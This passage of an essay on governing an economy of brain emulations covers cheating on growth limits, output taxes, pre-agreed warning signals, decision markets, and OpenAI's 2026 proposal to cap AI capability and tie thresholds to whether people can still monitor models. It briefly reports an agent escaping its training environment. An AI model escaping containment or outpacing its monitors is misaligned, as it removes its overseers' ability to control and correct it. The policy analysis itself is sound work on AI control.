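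If the world agreed to let em output double only once a year, countries would be strongly tempted to cheat. A country that secretly kept doubling its output every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year while the others doubled, increasing its output relative to theirs about 2,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument about industry run by AI, in which a single country that waived its permit rules could soon have most of the world's production. Inspectors might be able to spot a large em city, which in Hanson's description heats the air so much that it rises into tall clouds. A small site would be easier to hide, and it would soon grow large if it doubled every month.

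Hanson argued in 1994 that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst to tax them, than to delay or segregate them, because total wealth should rise. A tax would also slow growth somewhat. If it took half of what em firms would otherwise reinvest, output would double roughly every two months instead of every month. It would then grow 64-fold in a year, while an untaxed city's output would grow 64 times as much. A tax therefore needs nearly as much coordination as a limit, but governments could share the revenue with those who join, which could make an agreement easier to reach.

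### Rules made beforehand

Agreement would be easiest before anyone knew who would win. Hanson expects the first cities that support ems to gain an advantage, and until ems arrive nobody can be sure which cities those will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same reasoning for the United States and China. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything, so they could agree in advance to share, but a country that had already won would have no reason to sign.

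Governments could also agree on a starting signal. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything serious has begun. They suggest choosing a clear signal in advance, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. For ems, the signal might be producing 1% of world output. If em output then doubled every month, it would equal everyone else's in about six and a half months. If officials relied on quarterly statistics, they might not see the signal for four months, by which time ems would produce about 14% of world output. Counting em hardware or measuring its electricity use would give a much earlier warning.

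People who write rules early don't know what they will be regulating. When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose AI models during the negotiations. Negotiators of a treaty on ems would not have a similar chance to revise it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the century's main challenges would have missed many of them.

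Some rules would stay useful longer than others. A licence fee of $1,000 for each em firm would be worth almost nothing after a few months, whereas a tax of 1% on em output would bring in 4,096 times as much after a year without another vote. A rule giving every human a fixed share of em companies would work the same way. People could write these rules for dividing the gains without knowing much about the future, but they could not write equally simple rules about weapons that do not exist yet.

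People could also influence how suddenly ems arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways to slow an intelligence explosion, one of which is to start it earlier, so that the change spreads over more years and its peak is lower. Something similar applies to emulation. Like Salamon, Hanson thinks the change would be most gradual if computers were the last requirement to be met. He thinks the worst case would be for models of brain cells to come last, because the change would then be narrow and a surprise, so he recommends speeding up work on those models. That requires a research budget but no treaty, which makes it the easiest measure available. But with so many data centres already built, computers are unlikely to come last.

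### Decision markets

Hanson also proposes decision markets for governments that can't keep up. Suppose a government is considering a tax on em firms and cares about the share of the world's wealth that humans will own in six months. In two separate markets, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 for each percentage point of that share. Trades in the first market count only if the government adopts the tax, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. If the contract costs $30 in the first market and $25 in the second, traders expect the tax to raise the human share by five points, and the government adopts it.

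This would sensibly leave humans to decide what they want, which changes slowly, and fast ems with money at stake to work out how to get it. Prices can respond within seconds to news that a parliament would need weeks to consider, and traders don't have to explain their reasoning to anyone.

The prices could mislead, however. If a government were likely to adopt the tax only when humans were already doing well, the first contract would cost more even if the tax had no effect. Traders would also have little reason to bet on an outcome six months ahead if money invested elsewhere grew 64-fold in that time, so they would have to bet with shares that grew with the economy. Finally, someone would have to measure the human share of wealth honestly, even though ems would keep the records.

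Hanson expects em cities and clans to consider governing themselves through such markets, with profit or long-term influence as the goal. The method works equally well for any goal, so it would help humans only if they had set the goal and could make the result binding. They would have to do both before ems outgrew them.

### A limit on how clever machines may be

The AI industry's most prominent recent proposal on human control would do little about ems. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards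 before passing each one. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It came 17 months after Altman called the singularity manageable, and about two months after OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because an agent escaped from its training environment.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An em would predict text about as well as the person it was copied from, and making a trillion ems would not change that, so every worker in Hanson's economy would fall within the limit. The limit applies to the quality of a mind, but ems would gain their power from speed and numbers. Altman and Brockman were thinking about AI that is cleverer than people, which is the more likely problem.

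A limit on the total amount of machine work would apply to ems. If ems started out doing the work of a million people, doubled their output every month, and were limited to a tenth of the work humanity could do, they would reach the limit in about ten months. Governments could enforce the limit by controlling hardware, but they would face the same difficulties as with any other limit on copying.

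One idea in OpenAI's proposal would apply much sooner. According to Constantin, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. If everyone alive spent all their waking hours watching ems, they could keep up with about 5 million kilo-ems, or one in 200 if there were a billion. More plausibly, 8 million inspectors working eight-hour shifts could follow the work of fewer than 3 million people at human speed. If ems started out doing the work of a million people, their output would exceed what those inspectors could follow in about six weeks.
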